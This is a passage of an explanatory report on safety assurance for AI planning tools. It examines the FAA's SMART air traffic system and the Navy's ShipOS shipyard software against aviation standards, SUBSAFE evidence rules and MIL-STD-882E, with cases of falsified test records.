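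In September, two unrelated faults coincided. The British and November failures were common-cause failures. L3Harris, the contractor in November, blamed that failure on an incompatibility between two types of router. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause because the tool doesn't feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Johnson still drew a lesson for SMART from the episode, worrying that in the rush to modernise, "we are beginning to confuse speed with progress", as quoted in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026).

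If SMART stopped today, planners could presumably go back to the older flow system. Once the FAA retires that system, they will have no fallback unless the agency keeps another. In November, lawmakers asked the FAA what redundancies it had planned and gave it until the end of the month to reply.

A failure that goes unnoticed would be more dangerous than a shutdown. The British software stopped when it couldn't interpret its data, but if one of the 200 data streams froze, a forecasting tool might keep producing plausible plans from outdated weather data, and all 22 centers would receive them. SMART would need to check the age of its data and compare it with a second source. Tampering with the data could also lead to plausible but wrong plans. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, found gaps in how the FAA protects its systems from false and jammed radio signals,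 FedScoop reports.

### Aviation's assurance standards

The FAA's general process for changes to air traffic control is called safety risk management. Its steps, from identifying hazards to choosing controls, are much like those of ISO 14971 for medical devices. For SMART, one hazard would be a forecast that overloads a sector. The process should apply to any tool that could affect safety, and the presence of an embedded safety officer suggests that the FAA is doing some of this work. But lawmakers wrote in October that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and in November that they had still received nothing substantive showing that the agency had validated the system.

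Such an analysis determines how thoroughly engineers have to check the software. DO-278A, the main American standard for software in ground-based air traffic systems, has six assurance levels, from AL1 for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe to AL6 for software with no effect on safety. The strictest levels require full traceability and code coverage measurements, while AL6 requires almost nothing.

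SMART's assurance level therefore depends on how much the FAA relies on controllers to handle bad plans. A low level is reasonable if they always can, but the level should be higher if a bad plan can leave them too little time. The FAA's summary of SMART doesn't name a level. A high level would be a problem because tracing requirements and measuring code coverage work as badly for a neural network that predicts traffic as for an LLM.

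Aviation regulators are still writing the standards meant to fill that gap.

| Document | What it adds | Status | Visible link to SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* | Principles, such as introducing AI gradually and treating AI that keeps learning in use differently from AI that has finished learning | Published in 2024; a plan, not a set of requirements | None in the FAA's summary |
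| Proposals from EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator | Checks on training data, the learning process, explanations and human oversight, which vary with the AI's role | Proposed for consultation in November 2025 | None; EASA's rules don't bind the FAA |
| SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324 | A joint American and European process for developing machine learning for aircraft and ground systems | Still a draft in 2025 | None in the FAA's summary |

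In 2024, the FAA told FedScoop that it still had to adapt AI risk management methods from NIST and other institutions (*In deploying AI, the Federal Aviation Administration faces unique challenges*). The agency's roadmap, published that summer, recommends an incremental approach. The FAA can argue that SMART follows this advice because it began with planning rather than with keeping aircraft apart. But the lawmakers who asked GAO for an audit wanted to know why the agency had started in the congested airspace around Washington instead of somewhere simpler.

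SMART would probably fall into the lowest category of EASA's scheme, AI that assists a person. Its developer would still have to show that the training data represent the conditions in which the tool will work, including rare storms and unusual staffing, and that users can understand its output well enough to question it.

The House Democrats asked GAO to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments for SMART, its plans for testing and certifying the tool, and whether the agency has measurable standards for safety and reliability. The FAA could answer much of this by publishing the hazard analysis, the assurance level and a comparison of forecast with actual traffic for each sector. It should report stormy days separately, since a good average over 50 mostly calm days could hide poor forecasts on the stormy ones, when forecasts matter most. Publishing SMART's classification under the federal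 rule on high-impact AI would also show whether the FAA considers the tool's advice a principal basis for decisions.

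## Naval shipyards

Like SMART in air traffic control, the US Navy's shipyard software, ShipOS, helps managers plan. It doesn't give workers instructions for tasks such as welding a pipe. A bad plan also has to pass many inspections and sign-offs before it can hurt anyone, so the danger depends on how reliably those checks catch errors.

### How a yard controls a job

Suppose a shipyard has to replace a length of seawater pipe in a submarine. Engineers set the requirements, such as the alloy, wall thickness, welding method and test pressure, and turn them into a work document. A mechanic signs each step after doing it. An inspector witnesses the hold points, such as the check of the joint's fit before welding.

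If the new pipe is half a millimetre too thin, neither the mechanic nor the inspector may accept it. The yard has to replace it or ask authorised engineers to approve a departure from the specification. NAVSEA, the command that oversees ship design and repair, requires any request to deviate from its standard work items to be in writing, give the reasons and cover only one repair period (NAVSEA, 2024).

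Shipyard work can injure someone while it is being done, for example if a welder's torch ignites solvent vapour, or leave a defect that passes its tests and fails at sea years later. At a depth of 300 metres, seawater would enter a submarine through a hole 5 cm across at about 77 metres a second (the square root of 2 × 9.81 × 300). Even if the jet narrowed and reduced the flow to 60% of the ideal, more than five tonnes would come in every minute. The crew can't see inside a weld, so they depend on the yard's work and records.

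Engineers at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard in Maine kept adding details to the work document for one valve repair so that past problems wouldn't recur, according to DVIDS's *Model Line Drives Process Improvement in Nuclear Outside Machine Shop* (2026). The document became so prescriptive that work often stopped. In January 2026, engineers, mechanics, inspectors and welders met to remove excessive technical descriptions and practices that mechanics already knew from training. The next repair took four days, compared with an average of seven.

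That is only one repair, and four days is a measure of speed, not quality. But the people at the workshop probably knew why many of the details were there. An AI shortening the same document would have only the text, so it might cut a sentence that looks redundant but was added because someone got hurt.

### What the Navy has reported about ShipOS

The Navy announced ShipOS in December 2025, with up to $448 million in funding, according to Keel, a supplier that is installing the software. ShipOS uses commercial software from the data company Palantir and grew out of trials called "Warp Speed for Warships" at Electric Boat and Newport News, the two yards that build nuclear submarines (The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*). Yards keep their existing systems, and ShipOS combines the data from them, a Navy spokesperson said in *Navy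 Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* (2025).

The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (2025) reports that, in pilot programs, submarine schedule planning at Electric Boat fell from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes, and material review at Portsmouth fell from weeks to under an hour.

The Navy also claims that such tools can improve accuracy, but both of its results measure only time. A schedule made in ten minutes could contain more or fewer mistakes than the old one. Planners probably spent some of the 160 hours copying data by hand, which can introduce errors. DVIDS's *Technological Advantage from Deckplate to Deployment* attributes a higher risk of error in another Portsmouth process, the shipment of materials, to manual entry. Planners may also have spent some of those hours on the phone with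 foremen, learning about obstacles such as a compartment full of scaffolding. Still, fast planning has a safety benefit, because planners can redo the whole schedule when a part is late instead of patching the old one.

The second result is harder to interpret because the Navy doesn't define "material review". Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Bets on Palantir ShipOS to Unclog Submarine and Destroyer Production* takes it to mean analysing and approving large amounts of material. In manufacturing, the term often means deciding what to do with parts that don't meet their requirements. If ShipOS only gathers the documents for an engineer, finishing in under an hour is an improvement. If it recommends whether to accept a flawed casting, a wrong recommendation could put a defective part in a submarine's hull.

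To judge whether ShipOS makes work safer, an outsider would need figures from before and after its introduction on how often jobs are scheduled in the wrong order, how often the wrong material reaches a ship and how much work the yard has to redo. As of autumn 2026, nobody appears to have published these figures or an independent evaluation of ShipOS. The Department of War Inspector General's *Evaluation of the U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Quality Assurance Maintenance* (2026) assesses quality assurance on three submarines but does not evaluate the software.

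It may be that no one is collecting the data, even privately. Oakley (2026), in *Navy and Coast Guard Shipbuilding*, told Congress that GAO had reviewed the files for 15 of the government's most expensive investments in submarine builders and suppliers. Only three contained any monthly progress updates, and only two any quarterly reports. ShipOS is probably too recent to be among the 15.

Palantir's contract rewards speed. Its payments depend heavily on results such as cutting a particular valve's delivery time from 12 months to 10, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy, Palantir unveil ShipOS in a bid to boost nuclear sub production*. A Palantir manager told DefenseScoop that the company was "financially aligned" with building more boats faster. The Navy could also deduct money for faulty work, but the initial contract lasts only two years, and a weak weld can take longer than that to fail.

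The Navy has good reason to want speed. Navy Secretary John Phelan said in February that "slow decisions lose wars" (FedTech, *WEST 2026*, 2026). According to GAO's *Navy Readiness* (2026), the Navy's own shipyards finished only about 11% of major attack submarine maintenance on time between fiscal years 2016 and 2025.

Newport News has separate AI scheduling software, made by C3 AI. Defense One's *Task orders and bottlenecks* (2025) reports that 2,300 people in the yard's workshops do 5,200 jobs a week, and about 100 people plan the work in spreadsheets, or about 52 jobs each. Every job draws on 32 sources of data. The yard's chief technology officer said that by the end of 2026, everyone working on its ships would be "directed by what AI tells us to do".

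He was talking about which job to do next, not the steps within a job. But if workers have to follow the schedule, it is no longer just advice. The evidence for this software is also mainly about time. According to The Maritime Executive's *Huntington Ingalls Tries Out AI to Fight Schedule Delays* (2025), the owner of both yards reported significant improvements in keeping to schedule after a six-month trial at the sister yard, Ingalls.

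### How a wrong plan becomes a hazard

Suppose painters are due to use solvent in one compartment on Tuesday, and a welder is due to cut into the wall of the next compartment on Thursday. Steel arrives early, so the scheduling software moves the cutting to Tuesday. It has data on labour and materials but not on which compartments share a wall. If nobody notices the conflict, the torch could ignite the solvent vapour.

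Federal rules require tests for flammable vapour before welding or cutting in spaces that may contain it, and a worker often has to stand by to watch for fire, so someone would probably notice the danger. But conditions can change after the test. If the tester finds the air safe at eight o'clock and painters open their cans at ten, the certificate is out of date. A yard that reshuffles its jobs several times a day relies more heavily on people to repeat their tests.

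A wrong material decision is harder to catch. Two valves can fit the same pipe even though only one is approved for seawater at full depth. The other may pass its pressure test and then corrode for ten years. Suppose software makes 10,000 such choices a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong, and inspectors catch nine out of ten mistakes. One wrong part a year would still go into a submarine, and the yard could install several before the first one failed.

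Poor data make these mistakes more likely. *Potential for Applying Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Shipyards Processes* (Shearn, Debbink and Irwin, 2026), presented at a June 2026 meeting, describes problems that workshops at Newport News identified in finishing ships' compartments. The data were late, incomplete, conflicting, hard to find and not trusted.

Ingalls is trying to clean up its records with an LLM. Staff use Microsoft's Copilot to combine old databases and spreadsheets, fill gaps and remove duplicates. This could prevent many errors, since relying on a wrong spreadsheet is no safer than relying on an AI. But it could also create errors when part numbers are merged. If two numbers differ by one letter, one may be a typing mistake, or they may identify different alloys, so someone has to check the drawing or the part first.

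### SUBSAFE and objective quality evidence

The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably failed and let seawater into the engine room, though some analysts still dispute the cause. The submarine then lost power and couldn't empty its ballast tanks fast enough to surface.

The submarine Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last period in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with ultrasound, then a new method, and only where testing wouldn't delay the submarine. About 14% were below standard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that if the rest were similar, more than 400 joints could have been substandard. The test results gave the yard reason to worry about the untested joints, but the submarine still went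 to sea.

The Navy created the Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, in December 1963. It covers the parts that keep water out of a submarine and those that let it recover from flooding. The Navy had lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which was not SUBSAFE-certified. Better designs and training also helped reduce losses.

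SUBSAFE certification depends on "objective quality evidence", a statement of fact about the quality of a product or service, based on verifiable observations, measurements or tests. The statement can be a number, such as a wall thickness, or a description, such as "no cracks visible". If evidence is missing, the yard has to produce it or get approval for a departure from the requirements. An experienced welder's assurance that the joint is good can't replace it. Like a safety case, SUBSAFE requires evidence for a claim, but its rules already specify much of that evidence.

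### Could an AI's output count as evidence?

The answer depends on what the AI contributes. The table gives four invented examples from the seawater pipe job.

| Output | What supports it | Could it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Software records the pressure from a calibrated gauge | The measurement | Yes, if an auditor can trace the reading to the gauge and its calibration |
| An LLM tidies an inspector's note about the weld, and the inspector signs it | The inspector's observation | Perhaps, if the yard keeps the original and the meaning hasn't changed |
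| An LLM summarises 400 weld records as "all satisfactory" | The 400 records | No; the records are the evidence |
| An AI recommends accepting a thin pipe | Whatever data it used | No; it is an opinion, and an engineer has to approve the departure |

People who favour AI-generated records can point out that the definition doesn't require a human author. A tired inspector can leave a measurement out of a typed report or put it in the wrong column. Software can record every reading with the time and the instrument's number, and deadline pressure doesn't affect it. An AI that reads ultrasound scans is arguably a measuring instrument too. The yard could test the AI on welds with known flaws to find out how many it misses. The yard may never have tested its inspectors this way.

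The argument against using LLMs to draft inspection records is that they can write a convincing record of an inspection that never took place. An inspector's signature means that she saw the weld, and an auditor can ask her about it, but an LLM hasn't seen the weld. It might also change "no cracks visible" to "no cracks", which wrongly implies that a visual check also ruled out cracks inside the metal. An inspector who signs fifty such records at the end of a shift could easily miss the change.

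Shearn and colleagues describe a pilot at Ingalls in which an LLM reviews the remarks in non-compliance reports, identifies missing or unclear information, prompts staff to supply it and rewrites the text in a standard form. If someone writes "weld bad near frame 40", the tool can prompt them for the defect and its exact location. This should improve the reports, but the prompts could also pressure a worker to supply a detail he didn't check, and the rewriting could turn "looks cracked, not sure" into a firm finding.

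The yard should therefore keep the worker's own words beside the rewritten version and accept "not known" as an answer. An LLM can help express, find and organise evidence, but the evidence must come from a person who inspected the work or an instrument the yard has tested.

Other yards are bringing AI into their paperwork. An employee at Norfolk Naval Shipyard has used generative AI to help build emergency response packages, according to DVIDS's *Shipyard Resilience Team Builds Desk Guide* (2026). In Baltimore, the arms maker Anduril plans a yard for submarine parts that should start work in 2030, where one software platform will connect inspections and documentation (MarineLink's *US Navy, Anduril Unveil $6.6B Shipyard Plan for Submarine Parts Production*). Linked records would be easier to search, but if inspectors and auditors rely on the same platform, one software fault could mislead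 both.

### The Bradken and Newport News cases

Two recent cases show how human records have failed. Neither involved AI.

| | Bradken foundry, Tacoma | Newport News Shipbuilding |
|---|---|---|
| What inspectors missed | False results of strength and toughness tests on steel castings for submarine hulls | Welds made without following the required procedures |
| For how long | From 1985 to 2017 | The full period isn't public, but more than a year for at least one ship |
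| How it came to light | A laboratory employee noticed altered test cards | Reports from inside the company |

Bradken was the Navy's leading supplier of these castings. Elaine Thomas, its director of metallurgy, falsified results for more than 240 batches of steel, which the Justice Department called a substantial share of the foundry's work for the Navy. She told investigators that she thought the requirement to do some of the tests at −73 °C was stupid. The company told the Navy about the discrepancies in 2017 but at first wrongly suggested that they weren't due to fraud. It later paid $10.9 million to settle the government's claims, and a judge sentenced Thomas to 30 months in prison. There is no public evidence that any submarine's hull failed as a result.

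The certificates showed that the castings met the Navy's standard, so an LLM summarising them would have reported that they all passed. Software that compared the certificates with the original test cards might have caught the changes, unless Thomas had altered the cards first. Statistical software might also have flagged an unusually large number of results just above the pass mark.

Independently retesting the steel would have been more reliable, and could have exposed the fraud, which lasted 32 years. The tests would have had to use metal that the foundry hadn't selected, in a laboratory that hadn't seen the foundry's results. If one batch in ten was bad, a random sample of 29 batches would have had a 95% chance of including at least one bad batch (1 − 0.9²⁹).

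Newport News Shipbuilding said in September 2024 that some welders had knowingly violated procedures, but it had found no sign of malicious intent. The Navy secretary told Congress that the problem affected 26 vessels, three of them in service, and that those three were safe to operate. One of the three, the aircraft carrier George Washington, had left the yard in May 2023, about 16 months before the problem became public.

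A finished weld may not show whether the welder followed the procedure. If the welder doesn't clean one layer of metal before adding the next, for example, the new layer hides the omission, and an inspector who sees only the finished surface may accept the joint. An AI that relied on the signed work documents could miss the omission too. Sensors that record the current, temperature and timing of each pass would help more, although a welder could still skip a step the sensors don't measure without being detected.

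In both cases, someone inside the company spotted what the formal checks had missed. This is a reason to protect workers who report problems and to limit how much AI tidies the records. The Bradken employee could see that someone had altered the cards. If an LLM rewrites every record in the same style and the yard discards the originals, the next employee may see no sign of tampering.

### What the standards cover

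Three sets of rules matter most here, and none of them appears to contain requirements written specifically for AI.

| Rules | Main requirements | What they mean for an AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Fleet Maintenance Manual, which the Navy's fleet commanders issue | Approved written instructions for critical work, inspection records, and technical approval for departures | A step or limit that an AI has changed needs the same approval as any other change |
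| MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard (2012, amended in 2023) | Identify hazards, rate their severity and probability, reduce the risk, and have an official accept what remains | It covers software, including software that only advises people, but gives no method for machine learning |
| Federal safety rules for shipyards | Air tests before entry or welding, control of hazardous energy, and fire watches | The employer has the same duties whether a person or an AI planned the job |

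The fleet manual is the most useful of these for AI-written instructions. Before anyone disturbs a SUBSAFE part of an in-service submarine, the crew or yard has to define the work on a control form, and afterwards it has to show that it restored the part to its certified condition. If an AI changed the torque on a bolt, this process should treat the change as a departure, no matter who or what proposed it. The process works only if somebody notices the change. Even a reworded instruction is no longer the text that the engineers validated.

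MIL-STD-882E bases the amount of software checking on the worst possible harm and the software's degree of control. A planning tool that could contribute to a death but only influences a person's decision would fall into the third of five levels, which calls for analysis of its requirements and architecture, and thorough safety tests. Software that acts on its own with the same possible harm would fall into the first level, which adds analysis of the detailed design and the code. As with SMART, the planning tool's rating depends on people being able to catch a bad plan. If workers cannot depart from the schedule, the Navy should put the software in a stricter level.

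The standard applies only where a programme or contract requires it, and the Navy may regard ShipOS as business software. The spokesperson quoted in *Navy Partners With Palantir for $448 Million AI Submarine Shipbuilding Deal* said any AI added to ShipOS later would have to meet the Navy's requirements for cybersecurity and interoperability, but didn't mention safety. Other requirements may exist, but the military exemptions in the federal rule on high-impact AI make it hard for outsiders to check.

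The Navy could fill much of this gap without waiting for a new standard. It could require a hazard analysis for any software that changes the order of work or selects material, and tie Palantir's payments to errors as well as time. It could also mark AI-written text in work documents and inspection records, so that an investigator who finds a bad weld years later can tell which parts the inspector wrote.
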